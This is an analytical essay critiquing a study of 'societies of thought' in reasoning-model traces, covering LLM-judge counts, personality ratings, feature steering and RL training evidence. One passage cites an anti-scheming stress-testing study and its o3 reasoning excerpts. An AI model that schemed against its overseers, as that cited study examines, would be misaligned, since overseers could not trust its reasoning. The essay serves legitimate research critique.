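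These are raw counts per trace, and hard problems usually produce longer traces, so length probably explains some of the increase. Conflicts also don't always increase with difficulty. Gemini rated the logical deduction puzzles the easiest of all (1.1 out of 7) and the logical fallacy problems 4.2, yet R1's traces averaged 3.1 conflicts on the deduction puzzles and 2.1 on the fallacy problems. The paper's text describes basic logical deduction as a task with minimal dialogue, which does not fit its own table. The solver has to put objects in order from a few clues in these puzzles, and a natural method is to try arrangements and reject those that fail. Perhaps the conflict count depends on how often a task requires this trial and error, as well as on how hard it is.

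### How the judge finds perspectives

In a second task, the team had Gemini count the perspectives in each trace. For each perspective, Gemini then filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire from that point of view and wrote a short description of that perspective's expertise. Finally, it assigned every stretch of text in the trace to one of the perspectives.

One of R1's traces concerns a chemistry problem that describes a four-step synthesis and asks how many chemically distinct hydrogen atoms the final product has. Gemini found five perspectives in the trace: a planner who works through the steps, an "associative expert" who recalls similar reactions, a builder who tries to picture and name the molecules, a critical verifier, and a pragmatist who thinks about how to settle on an answer.

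Much of the trace is about what one ingredient turns into when heated with sodium iodide. Passages assigned to the associative expert cite a similar compound, built on a benzene ring, that gives a reactive molecule called o-xylylene. Passages assigned to the verifier contain the objection that this ingredient has no benzene ring. The objection appears three times, and the third time it is followed by the conclusion that the ingredient would lose hydrogen and bromine and so become o-xylylene anyway. A passage assigned to the builder then identifies the product as o-xylylene, and the next passage opens with "Yes, that makes sense".

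That exchange is the best example in the paper of a dialogue with some substance, because the objection led the model to replace a loose analogy with a derivation. V3, on the same problem, stayed vague about every product and chose 8 as "a reasonable estimate", which was wrong. (The paper prints R1's trace only as far as the second step of the synthesis, so readers cannot see which answer it reached.)

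However, the five roles overlap. Some passages assigned to the associative expert contain the verifier's objection that the ingredient is "not aromatic", and the verifier's own passage contains the answer. One could also read the text as a single chemist remembering something, doubting it and working it out.

The judge's instructions make it likely to find several perspectives in any trace that contains ordinary problem-solving. They define a perspective as a distinct "reasoning role", with signs that include words such as "but", "wait" and "actually", corrections, and moves between setting up a problem, calculating, verifying and summarising. The judge must treat "each identifiable shift as a boundary between perspectives". A student who sets up an equation, solves it, writes "wait, let me check" and corrects a sign error has given four or five of these signs. The number of perspectives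 is therefore not independent evidence beyond the count of behaviours, since both depend on much the same words.

### Personality and expertise

For each trait, the paper measures the diversity of a trace by the standard deviation of the scores across its perspectives:

P = √( (1/N) Σ (vᵢ − v̄)² )

Here N is the number of perspectives, vᵢ is the score of perspective i, and v̄ is the average score. The five perspectives in the chemistry trace scored 4, 4, 3, 1 (the verifier) and 3 for agreeableness. The average is 3 and the squared differences from it add up to 6, so P is √(6/5), or about 1.1. A trace with one perspective scores 0 by definition.

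Kim and colleagues found more diversity in the reasoning models than in their counterparts on four of the five traits, after allowing for the number of perspectives. The gap was widest for neuroticism (0.57 for R1 and 0.83 for QwQ), followed by agreeableness (0.30 and 0.49), and was smaller for extraversion and openness. On conscientiousness, the reasoning models were less diverse. They compare this pattern with research on human teams, where diversity in extraversion and neuroticism seems to help and diversity in conscientiousness seems to hurt.

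The apparent differences in personality may simply reflect the items on the questionnaire. Two items measure agreeableness by whether someone is generally trusting and whether they tend to find fault with others, and two measure neuroticism by whether someone is relaxed under stress and whether they get nervous easily. A passage that checks earlier work finds fault with it, and a passage in which the model struggles sounds nervous. The builder in the chemistry trace, which Gemini described as "struggling with complexity", got the maximum score for neuroticism. So a trace with some confident passages, some doubtful ones and some checking will look like a group of people with different temperaments. To show that there are personalities in any stronger sense, one would want to see the same character reappear with the same traits on a different problem.

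To measure diversity of expertise, the team converted each written description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how far the descriptions in a trace lay from their common centre. Reasoning models scored higher here as well (by 0.18 for R1 and 0.25 for QwQ). But in the chemistry trace, the descriptions mostly name jobs in solving a problem, such as planning or verifying, and all five perspectives draw on the same chemistry, so they differ less in expertise than a physicist and a novelist would.

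The researchers also looked for personality and expertise in a network's internal activity. They fed traces from four models, including R1, into a small Llama model and recorded which of its features became active. A feature is a pattern of activity that seems to stand for some concept. R1's traces activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise. This is useful further evidence about the text of the traces, but it reveals nothing about R1's own internal activity, because the features were measured in the Llama model.

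The labels on such features are also unreliable. In another experiment, the team strengthened one feature inside a small reasoning model and listed the personality and expertise features that then became more active. Feature 26139 is on both lists, described as "phrases related to social interaction and community engagement" on the personality list and "mathematical concepts related to integers and their properties" on the expertise list. The model was solving arithmetic puzzles, so the second description seems much more likely. Feature 14476 is also on both lists, with emotional themes as its description on one and quantities and units on the other. Some of the measured increase in personality features may well reflect the model doing arithmetic.

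### Can the judge tell one voice from several?

Kim and colleagues tested their language-model judge, Gemini, more carefully than many researchers do. For the four conversational behaviours, they compared Gemini's counts with those of a human rater and of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, using a correlation that reaches 1 when two raters agree perfectly. Agreement with GPT-5.2 averaged 0.86. Agreement with the human was lower, ranging from 0.63 for question and answer to 0.86 for conflict of perspectives. These figures show that different raters using the same definitions find roughly the same things, but agreement can't show whether the definitions identify anything social.

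The team checked how well Gemini identifies perspectives using transcripts of 1,196 public debates held by Intelligence Squared, each with two to eight participants. The researchers removed the speakers' names, ran the text together into one block and asked Gemini how many people were talking. Its estimates correlated with the true numbers at 0.86. It assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers, 76% when there were three and 69% when there were four. The variety of expertise it described correlated moderately, at 0.55, with the variety in the speakers' real biographies. The team reports no such check of the personality ratings.

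These are good results, but every transcript had at least two speakers. The test shows that Gemini can tell several speakers apart, but not that it would answer "one" when a single person argues with herself, which is the point in dispute with reasoning traces. The correlation also only measures whether debates with more speakers got higher estimates, so a judge that counted two too many speakers in every debate would still score a perfect 1.

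Real debaters are easier to tell apart, too. They hold opposed positions, address each other, and have a moderator who calls time. The instructions for dividing up the text even mention moderators and one-minute warnings. A fairer test would use recordings of people thinking aloud. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published many transcripts of people working alone on puzzles, who ask themselves questions, abandon attempts and go back. Newell and Simon described each transcript as one person's search through a space of possible steps. If Gemini found three perspectives in a typical transcript of this kind, finding three in a trace by R1 would be very weak evidence of multi-perspective behaviour.

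The printed examples also contain some mistakes. When R1 was rewording the sentence about hatred, Gemini marked the suggestion "I hurled my hatred into the fiery blaze" as a show of antagonism. It seems to have mistaken the sentence's violent language for hostility between speakers. In the same trace, one long passage appears twice in the annotation, first divided among five perspectives and then assigned entirely to one of them, probably because the judge identifies each turn by its first ten words and two turns start with the same ten. Such errors don't necessarily distort an average over thousands of traces, but they are a reason not to rely much on the list of perspectives for any single trace.

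### Self-correction under a social name

Kim and colleagues give "Wait, that can't be right" as an example of a conflict of perspectives, but other researchers would call it checking. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) describe traces in terms of four habits of a single solver: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. Kim and colleagues also counted these habits, using the earlier team's instructions, and treat them as separate from the conversational behaviours.

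The two sets overlap heavily. At one point in the chemistry trace, R1 proposes a name for a molecule and rejects it in the next word, "No". For that line, the judge recorded a question and answer, a conflict of perspectives, a request for information, a disagreement, a show of tension, a verification and a backtrack. When conflict and backtracking rise together in the data, the judge has often counted the same words under both headings.

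The trace from step 120 of the Countdown training, in which the judge found two personas, shows the difficulty even more clearly. The model had to reach 14 from 3, 56, 66 and 44, and made eight attempts. The first four failed, and the judge recorded them as both four conflicts of perspectives and four verifications. Before the fifth, the model wrote "another approach", and the judge recorded a perspective shift. But the fifth attempt, (66 + 44) + 56 − 3, was the same calculation as the third, (56 + 66) + 44 − 3, in a different order, and the seventh repeated it again. The eight attempts contain only four different calculations.

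None of the attempts could have worked, because each combines all four numbers using only addition and subtraction, and since 3 is the only odd number among them, the result is always odd. The judge described the second persona as an evaluator that can "identify patterns of failure", but the lines assigned to it contain no mention of this pattern, only statements that no combination has worked, that a new approach is needed, and finally that the puzzle may be impossible. This was a small model partway through training, so the example is weak evidence about how well R1 reasons, but it shows that the judge can record a shift of perspective when only the wording has changed.

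In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), Marjanović, Patel and colleagues describe R1's traces as a sequence of stages. The model restates the problem, works through it to a provisional answer (they call this the "bloom"), reconsiders its work in a series of "reconstruction" cycles, and then commits to an answer. They found that R1 often returns to formulations it has already explored, which they call rumination, and that beyond a certain length more reasoning can make its answers worse. Their account doesn't mention perspectives, and under it, a "wait" that Kim's team would count as one perspective challenging another may only be the same solver starting another cycle.

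R1's chemistry trace fits either description. It recalls the same reaction of the same benzene compound four times, which looks like rumination, and it repeats the objection but then answers it. A researcher could distinguish the two accounts by measuring how often the text after a shift contains something new, such as a different sum or candidate molecule. The current counts do not include this.

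The social labels capture something that the list of cognitive habits misses. A model can verify an answer without asking a question, by writing "Check: 8 × 4 = 32" and moving on, but R1 and QwQ tend to ask and then reply, and they voice agreement as well as doubt. However, the labels also imply a second party, for which there is no evidence. One person can ask and answer questions alone, as Socrates thought the soul did, and the judge cannot tell this from two people talking.

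### Later versions and later models

The paper first appeared in January 2026 and was later accepted by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In the ICML abstract, Kim and colleagues keep the main claims but soften some of the wording. They no longer call the diversification of perspectives "deliberate" or say that base models develop conversational behaviours "spontaneously". They also drop the claim that training on dialogues beats training on monologues, and compare dialogue training only with the base models. They still say that reasoning models activate "broader conflict", without mentioning that this difference was not found for R1.

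In a third abstract, on Google's research site, Kim and colleagues credit the social behaviours with over 60% of the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy, while the figure in the January paper is more than 20%. Both estimates come from a statistical model of what makes the answers better, and a gap this wide suggests that the estimate depends a good deal on how the researchers set up that model.

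All the measurements of full-sized reasoning models come from versions of R1 and QwQ from the first half of 2025. Outsiders can't easily repeat them on the best-known commercial models. OpenAI has shown users summaries instead of raw traces since it released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and Anthropic and Google now do the same for many of their models. Summaries can't be used for these measurements, because the summarizer may remove every "wait" or put the text into the tidy form of a report, as V3 did unprompted. Researchers can still run the same counts on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because these models print the whole trace.

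Later models may not all give the same result. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) includes excerpts of raw reasoning from o3, an OpenAI model that was also trained heavily with reinforcement learning. Parts of these excerpts are clipped and strangely worded, with ordinary words such as "illusions" and "overshadow" recurring where they make no obvious sense, and they do not read much like a discussion among colleagues.

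## Did training create the behaviour or bring out what the models had read?

Evans and colleagues claim that training led models to social reasoning "through optimization pressure alone". Testing this requires following a model while it learns, rather than comparing finished models such as R1 and V3. Kim and colleagues did so with the Countdown puzzle.

The researchers trained the base model Qwen-2.5-3B for 250 steps, rewarding only correct answers (90% of the score) and layout (10%). They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much a single update can change the model. Every ten steps, they tested the model on 1,024 puzzles held out of training, and a language-model judge counted the conversational behaviours in its traces.

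Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Question-and-answer behaviour increased first. Conflicts of perspective and perspective shifts then rose together until the shifts peaked near step 160 and began to fall. Kim and colleagues think the model had by then learned to reach answers with fewer changes of approach. Reconciliation hardly rose, which they take to mean that the approaches in a trace compete rather than combine.

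The puzzle may be the reason for that last result. If the target is 32 and two attempts come to 29 and 40, both are wrong and there is nothing to reconcile. On the wider set of problems that the team used for finished models, R1 did reconcile views more often than V3.

Some of the early rise in accuracy from near zero may come from learning to answer in the required format rather than learning to solve puzzles. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a related base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on five sets of maths problems. It averaged 38.2% when given only the question and 0.0% with DeepSeek's template, which specifies separate tagged blocks for the reasoning and the answer. Kim's team asked for a similar layout.

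### How a habit spreads without a reward of its own

A small calculation shows how a reward for correct answers can make dialogue more common. Suppose that a model writes dialogue-like traces in 10% of its attempts and monologues in the rest, and that dialogues succeed half the time and monologues one time in five. A simple training rule multiplies the weight of each kind of trace by e raised to the power of its success rate, which is e^0.5 for dialogue and e^0.2 for monologue. The odds of dialogue, meaning its share divided by the share of monologue, then grow by a factor of e^0.3, or about 1.35, at each update. They start at 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, so after n updates they are

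odds(n) = (1/9) × e^(0.3n)

After seven updates the odds are 0.91, so dialogue makes up 48% of traces. After eight, the odds are 1.22 and dialogue's share is 55%. PPO is more complicated than this rule and works token by token, but it also tends to make whatever is correlated with success more common.

Now suppose instead that dialogue does nothing. What matters is whether the model checks its work, and it does so in 80% of dialogues and 20% of monologues. Traces with a check succeed 60% of the time and traces without one 10% of the time, whatever their style. The success rates of the two styles are then

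dialogue: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5

monologue: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2

These rates are the same as before. As long as checking stays tied to dialogue in these proportions, dialogue takes over just as fast, even though it contributes nothing.

The two cases differ only if training can affect checking separately from dialogue style. At the start, 8% of traces are dialogues with a check and 18% are monologues with a check, so dialogues make up 8/26, or 31%, of the traces with a check. If each update favours traces with a check regardless of style, nearly all traces will soon contain one, and the share of dialogues will level off at 31%.

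| Updates | Share of dialogue if it helps, or if checking stays tied to it | Share of dialogue if training can separate the two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 27% | 23% |
| 8 | 55% | 29% |
| 16 | 93% | 31% |

The share of dialogue triples even in the last column. A researcher would have trouble telling the columns apart in the first few updates.

A distinction drawn by the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober helps explain this example. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), he separates selection of a trait, which describes the outcome of a process, from selection for a trait, which identifies the cause. He illustrates this with a child's toy, a closed tube containing balls of several sizes and a series of partitions whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. When the child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls reach the lowest level, and these all happen to be green. There has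 been selection of green balls, because they ended up at the bottom, but the selection was for small size, because size let them through the holes.

Kim's training curves establish selection of conversational behaviours. They are much weaker evidence of selection for them, because verification and backtracking rose over the same period. The caption to the curves goes further, stating that the untreated model catches up with one trained on dialogues beforehand, and "does so by adopting conversational behaviours". Two curves that rise together cannot support that "by". (The comparison between models that start from dialogues and models that start from monologues is a better test, and belongs with the other evidence on whether dialogue improves answers.)

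Conversational behaviour could also be a by-product of longer traces. Liu and colleagues point out that common training software divides the penalty for a wrong attempt by the attempt's length, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens does. Early in training, when most answers are wrong, this favours long traces whether or not the length helps. Their list of affected software includes Verl, the framework that Kim's team used. It is unclear whether Kim's version still had this problem, or how much it mattered in the Countdown run. Kim's methods section describes an adjustment for length in the comparison of R1 with V3, but not in these curves.

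### What base models bring with them

Kim's run closely repeats an earlier one by Gandhi and colleagues, who trained the same base model, Qwen, on the same puzzle, also with PPO for 250 steps. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model of similar size, reached only 30% after identical training. The two had started out about equally bad at the puzzle. But before any reinforcement learning, Qwen already showed all four of the problem-solving habits that Gandhi's team looked for, such as verification and backtracking, more often than Llama did. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in some successful attempts, so it can't strengthen verification in a model that never checks its work.

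Gandhi and colleagues tested whether these starting habits caused the difference by teaching them to Llama before the reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned it on Countdown solutions, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that displayed chosen habits. After reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen or better. It did just as well when every example solution was wrong, as long as the examples showed the habits. When the examples contained only meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30–35%. These results make it unlikely that extra length alone, or knowledge of correct solutions, explains the gain.

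They then changed what Llama had read. They sorted mathematical web pages by whether the text contained the four habits, had a model rewrite both sets in the same question-and-answer format, and continued Llama's pre-training on 8.3 million tokens from one set or the other. After reinforcement learning, the Llama given pages with the habits matched Qwen, while the Llama given the other pages improved little. This is the best evidence that what a model has read affects what reinforcement learning can bring out, because the researchers controlled what Llama read in the added pre-training.

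Their results also contain something close to the tied habits of the worked example. When Llama started with all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened subgoal setting and working backwards. When Llama started with backtracking and only one of the two habits that had weakened, that habit survived. The reward was the same, so whether a habit survived depended partly on which other habits the model started with. Later in training, Qwen also stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and went through one candidate after another. In Kim's nearly identical experiment, questions and conflicts rose to the end, so the two experiments gave different results on whether a model keeps writing comments to itself once it is good at the puzzle.

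These four habits are forms of checking and planning, and a person can do all of them in one voice. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, shows signs of something more conversational before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave it 500 maths questions and found a fair amount of self-reflection. One answer, about Pascal's triangle, includes the words "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." People put stage directions between asterisks in online chat. The model had not been rewarded for correct mathematics, so it must have learned this style from its training text.

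Liu and colleagues also examined R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from V3-Base by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected on its work more often than V3-Base did, but they found that more reflection was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

### Where "wait" comes from

In the most thorough work on the question, *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted the word "wait" in the output of 120 models and training checkpoints, mostly on a set of 500 maths problems. Eighteen of the models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from base models that almost never wrote the word. Their accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18, "wait" still appeared fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens, and other openers such as "hmm" and "hold on" did not take its place.

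Models picked up the word "wait" from training text. OLMo-3's developers released checkpoints from every stage of training, so researchers can trace when the word appeared. After the main part of pre-training, the model wrote "wait" about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After mid-training, a later stage on selected data that included reasoning traces, it wrote the word 4.03 times per 1,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from 4.9 to about 12. The word also appeared in 13 of 14 models that developers had fine-tuned on reasoning traces, starting from base models that didn't use it.

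One exception is a base model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens before reinforcement learning and 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens afterwards, mostly to correct itself. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent, because Alibaba had increased the share of reasoning text and synthetic data in the pre-training. That is plausible, but someone trying to save the theory that training brings out what models had read would say the same. The run does show that a reward for correct answers can make a very rare word much more common.

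Reinforcement learning changed when OLMo-3 used the word "wait" as well as how often. Kou and colleagues gave the model the beginnings of solutions, some correct and some with one arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it appeared after 47.1% of the beginnings with an error and 19.9% of those without. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The word had become a better sign of an error, although it also appeared more often when there was none. Here training did not create the expression, but it went beyond mimicry by teaching the model to use it more aptly.

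Other training runs eliminated the word "wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait", until it wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it did not write "wait" once in three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. A length limit may partly explain the change, because long responses that reached it received no reward, but the word also nearly disappeared under a much higher limit.

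This is evidence about vocabulary, and a model can reconsider a step without writing "wait". The lines Kim's team quote from step 120, such as "Again no luck", contain none of the expressions Kou's team tracked, so both sets of results can be right. But if reinforcement learning can add 40 points of accuracy without the most familiar sign of inner dialogue, then models don't need to develop such dialogue, at least in that form, to improve.

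Kou and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with trends measured by a language-model judge. A panel of experts labelled 60 sentences from OLMo-3, taken from before and after reinforcement learning, and the share they labelled as revising an earlier step rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One language-model judge's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it labelled early text as revision where the experts did not. A second judge got the direction right. Kim's team included 50 traces from their training run when they compared their judge with a human, and agreement was reasonable. But agreement was also roughly reasonable for the judge that reversed the trend, so agreement over a mixed sample of traces does not guarantee that a judge will measure changes over training correctly.

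Other studies also find that different starting points lead to different results. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports distinct patterns of behaviour in different base models given the same kind of training. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues pre-trained models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text in several formats, and found that reinforcement learning drove the output towards one format already in the mixture. The size of the model could affect which format came to dominate. If optimisation led to inner dialogue whatever the starting point, one would expect these results to be more alike.

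### Did R1 and QwQ see examples first?

Soon after naming R1 and QwQ-32B, Evans and colleagues write, "None of these models were trained to produce societies of thought". This is true in that nobody is known to have set out to make either model simulate a group. But it also suggests that the dialogue appeared unprompted after the developers rewarded correct answers, which does not match the published accounts of how they built the two models.

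The description fits R1-Zero, but Kim's team measured R1, which was trained differently. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from V3-Base, with rewards for accuracy and format and no other training after the pre-training. DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" during this run, when the model began to reconsider what it had written. For R1, according to DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the company fine-tuned the base model on thousands of example traces before the main reinforcement learning. It chose these traces, which it calls cold-start data, to show a conversational way of thinking that people would find natural to read, so a conversational style was part of what it taught R1 by example.

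Qwen has published less about QwQ-32B. Its announcement mentions that reinforcement learning started from a cold-start checkpoint but doesn't describe the examples used to train that checkpoint. Kou and colleagues classify QwQ as a model fine-tuned on reasoning traces, and their counts support this. Other researchers trained Open-Reasoner-Zero from the same 32-billion-parameter base by reinforcement learning alone, and it wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. QwQ writes it 4.4 times per thousand tokens, more than two thousand times as often. The two training recipes differ in other ways, but reinforcement learning from this base clearly does not always lead to QwQ's style of writing.

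So the large differences between R1 and V3, or between QwQ and its counterpart, cannot show that conversational behaviour emerges from a reward for accuracy. The evidence for that claim comes mainly from the Countdown run, which used a three-billion-parameter model, and from R1-Zero, whose base model already wrote "wait" before it was trained with that reward.

### Is it a rediscovery?

To rediscover something is to find it without having learned it from someone who found it earlier. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind described in 2017, is a clear example. It learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and found corner sequences that Go players had worked out over centuries. Because the program and the players found them independently, there is some evidence that the sequences are good.

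Language models are in a different position, which Evans and colleagues describe later in the same essay. They write that such models learn from "the accumulated output of human social cognition", and they call every parameter "a compressed residue of communicative exchange". If so, a model that writes in the manner of a conversation is repeating a feature of its source. Biologists make a similar distinction between traits that evolved separately and traits inherited from a common ancestor. The camera-like eyes of octopuses and humans evolved separately, so they count as two pieces of evidence that such an eye is a good design. Sparrows and eagles inherited their wings from a common ancestor, so their wings count as only one piece of evidence for that design.

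To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a model trained on human text would write inner dialogue with a probability of 0.9 if the social theory of reasoning were true and 0.8 if it were false, because the text contains such dialogue either way. Observing the dialogue would then multiply the odds on the theory by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which barely changes them. For a system that had never been exposed to conversation, the probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.05, and the same observation would multiply the odds by ten.

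Evans and colleagues reasonably reply that training text also contains a great deal of monologue, especially in mathematics. Gandhi and colleagues examined 200,000 mathematical documents and found that verification and backtracking were infrequent even there. A model that merely imitated its sources would write like a textbook. If reinforcement learning makes a rare way of writing common, the reward has added information that the text did not contain, which is that this way of writing goes with correct answers.

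This is right, and it is why the inheritance does not make the training results worthless. But "goes with" is selection of, and the social theory needs selection for. It also matters that the results vary so much with the base model and the recipe. What the evidence supports is that reinforcement learning sometimes retains and sharpens argumentative habits that people had already written down. Models trained on human dialogue are not independent witnesses for the theory that reasoning is social, and "rediscovering" presents them as if they were. (None of this settles whether the behaviour is genuine reasoning, since people also learn to argue from other people.)

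A proper test would need a model that had never read a conversation. Researchers could pre-train one on formal proofs, program code without comments, and worked calculations without commentary. They would have to leave out ordinary expository prose as well as transcripts and forums, because such prose often raises an objection and answers it. The model would also have to solve a few puzzles by luck before reinforcement learning began, or there would be no successes to reward. Countdown would suit this test because a program can write out any number of searches in pure arithmetic.

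A second model would get the same mathematical material plus ordinary conversations about cooking or football, and both would then go through the same reinforcement learning, several times over. Because the first model would not know the words "wait" or "we", the researchers would have to look in the network's activity for separate recurring patterns, one for proposing steps and another for rejecting them.

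If both models developed an exchange of this kind, "rediscovering" would be the right word. If only the second did, it would have inherited the exchange from human conversation. The first model might also learn to check its work and go back without anything resembling a second party. Optimisation alone would then have produced the checking, while the voices would have come from human conversation.

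## Does the inner dialogue make the answers better?

In the Countdown training run, conversation and checking became more common together, so the run could not show which improved the answers. To separate them, Kim and colleagues changed the dialogue and measured accuracy in two experiments. In one, they altered a model's internal activity while it wrote. In the other, they trained models on different examples before reinforcement learning.

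### Strengthening one feature

At each layer of a language model, the activity for a token is a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the model used here. A single number rarely means anything by itself, because the network spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to untangle them. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each list h, approximately, as a sum of a few of them:

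h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, or feature, and each a is the strength of that feature at the moment. Training pushes nearly all the a's to zero. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the passages where it is active.

Kim and colleagues used a dictionary of 32,768 features for one middle layer of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a distilled model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the output of the larger R1. For each feature, a language model read about 50 passages and judged how many were conversations. From the features that were active mostly in conversation and near the start of sentences, the researchers picked number 30939, which is active on words like "Oh!" when one person reacts to another. About 66% of its passages were conversational, and it is active on roughly one token in 6,000.

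To steer the model, they added this feature's direction to the network's activity at every token:

h′ = h + s × d

A positive s strengthens the feature and a negative s weakens it. The model attempted 1,024 Countdown puzzles at each setting. Its accuracy was 27.1% without steering, 54.8% with s at 10, and 23.8% with s at −10. At 15 in either direction accuracy suffered, and the researchers left those settings out. (A language model marked the answers, an odd choice for sums that a short program could check exactly.)

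The table shows how the steered traces differed from the unsteered ones. All figures except accuracy are changes in the average number of instances per trace.

| | Feature weakened (−10) | Feature strengthened (+10) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −3.3 points | +27.7 points |
| Question and answer | −0.83 | +2.20 |
| Perspective shift | −0.97 | +1.16 |
| Conflict of perspectives | −1.35 | +1.06 |
| Reconciliation | −0.05 | +0.42 |
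| Verification | −2.30 | +5.82 |
| Backtracking | −1.14 | +0.88 |

Strengthening the feature raised accuracy a lot, while weakening it lowered accuracy only slightly. The small loss is harder to explain if the dialogue produced the right answers, because weakening removed more conflicts than strengthening added. If adding and removing a conflict changed accuracy by the same amount, removing 1.35 per trace would have lowered it by about 35 points, which is more than the model's original 27.1, but it fell by 3.3. The loss may have been limited because some puzzles are easy enough to solve without reconsidering, and the model may have solved few others to begin with. Even so, the unsteered model seems to have gained very little from the dialogue it wrote.

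The choice of feature also matters. To check that steering does not help in general, Kim and colleagues tried 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones on 16 puzzles each. Accuracy was 4.17 points higher with the conversational features (95% interval 1.6 to 6.8). This is the fairest test in the experiment because nobody picked the features by hand. The advantage is small compared with the 27.7-point gain from feature 30939, so most of that gain must come from something the average conversational feature lacks.

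### Dialogue or more attempts?

One candidate is persistence. Countdown is hard to solve but easy to check, so a model that keeps trying will usually do better than one that stops early. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.271, independently of the others. The chance of success after k attempts is then

1 − (1 − 0.271)ᵏ

This reaches 54.8% when k is about 2.5. Real puzzles differ in difficulty, so the model would need more attempts than that, but it probably made them. Strengthening the feature added almost six verifications per trace, and the judge counted a verification whenever a trace compared a result with the target, which in Countdown usually happens at the end of an attempt.

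The printed examples fit this explanation. Without steering, the trace for the target of 75 is one paragraph long and ends with an equation that comes to 127.6 and contains numbers the puzzle never supplied, such as 2.5 and 1.5. With the feature weakened, the trace ends with the claim that (46 + 54) / 2 + 77 − 27 equals 75, when it equals 100. Neither trace includes a check of the final equation. With the feature strengthened, the trace has many failed attempts before the answer and a check after it. It opens with "Okay, so I have this problem", a typical opening for long traces from R1-family models. Steering may therefore have moved the model from writing short reports to writing the long working it had learned from R1, and the conversational manner may have come with the working.

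Retrying would still be a benefit, and if phrases like "another idea" led the model to retry, the dialogue would be partly responsible for it. But steering changes the network's activity before any words appear, so it cannot show whether the phrases caused the new attempts or one internal change caused both. A useful comparison would give the unsteered model as many tokens as the steered one used, spread over separate attempts, and accept the first equation that reached the target. Kim and colleagues adjusted for length when they counted conversational behaviours, but they reported accuracy as unadjusted percentages.

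They did try to divide the gain into parts with a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions. In simplified form it is

checking = a × steering + error

accuracy = c × steering + b × checking + error

Here "checking" stands for the four problem-solving habits that Gandhi and colleagues described, such as verification and subgoal setting. The indirect effect, a × b, is the part of the gain that passes through those habits, estimated at 0.066. The direct effect, c, is the rest of the gain, estimated at 0.228. About 22% of the gain therefore passed through the four habits.

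The direct effect of 0.228 measures everything the steering did apart from the four habits, because these equations do not include the four conversational behaviours. Kim and colleagues take the effect as a sign that conversational features themselves help the model explore possible solutions, but this is less well supported than the label "direct" suggests. Conversation could contribute to the effect, but so could longer traces, fewer invented numbers, or attempts that the judge did not count as checks.

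### How much of the advantage does dialogue explain?

Steering an eight-billion-parameter model on one puzzle reveals little about why R1 and QwQ outperform ordinary models on science and mathematics. To study this advantage, Kim and colleagues fitted a second structural equation model to 7,738 of their benchmark problems. It includes the four conversational behaviours, the four groups of social roles and the four problem-solving habits, and controls for the problem and trace length. They conclude that social behaviours explain more than 20% of the accuracy advantage, both directly and through the problem-solving habits.

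The table uses the published coefficients to show how much each behaviour contributes to this share. Each contribution is the number of extra instances in a reasoning model's trace multiplied by the change in accuracy associated with each instance. The results are approximate because the coefficients are rounded.

| | Extra instances per trace | Accuracy per instance | Product, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
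| Question and answer | 4.0 | +0.009 | +3.6 |
| Perspective shift | 3.3 | −0.006 | −2.0 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 2.8 | −0.006 | −1.7 |
| Reconciliation | 1.7 | +0.001 | +0.2 |
| Positive roles | 4.0 | +0.020 | +8.0 |
| Negative roles | 9.2 | −0.001 | −0.9 |
| Asking | 3.3 | +0.001 | +0.3 |
| Giving | 46.8 | 0.000 | about 0 |

Perspective shifts and conflicts, the two behaviours that most resemble a debate, are associated with lower accuracy, and both coefficients are statistically significant. Their combined effect cancels the contribution of questions and answers, so nearly all of the net social effect comes from the positive roles.

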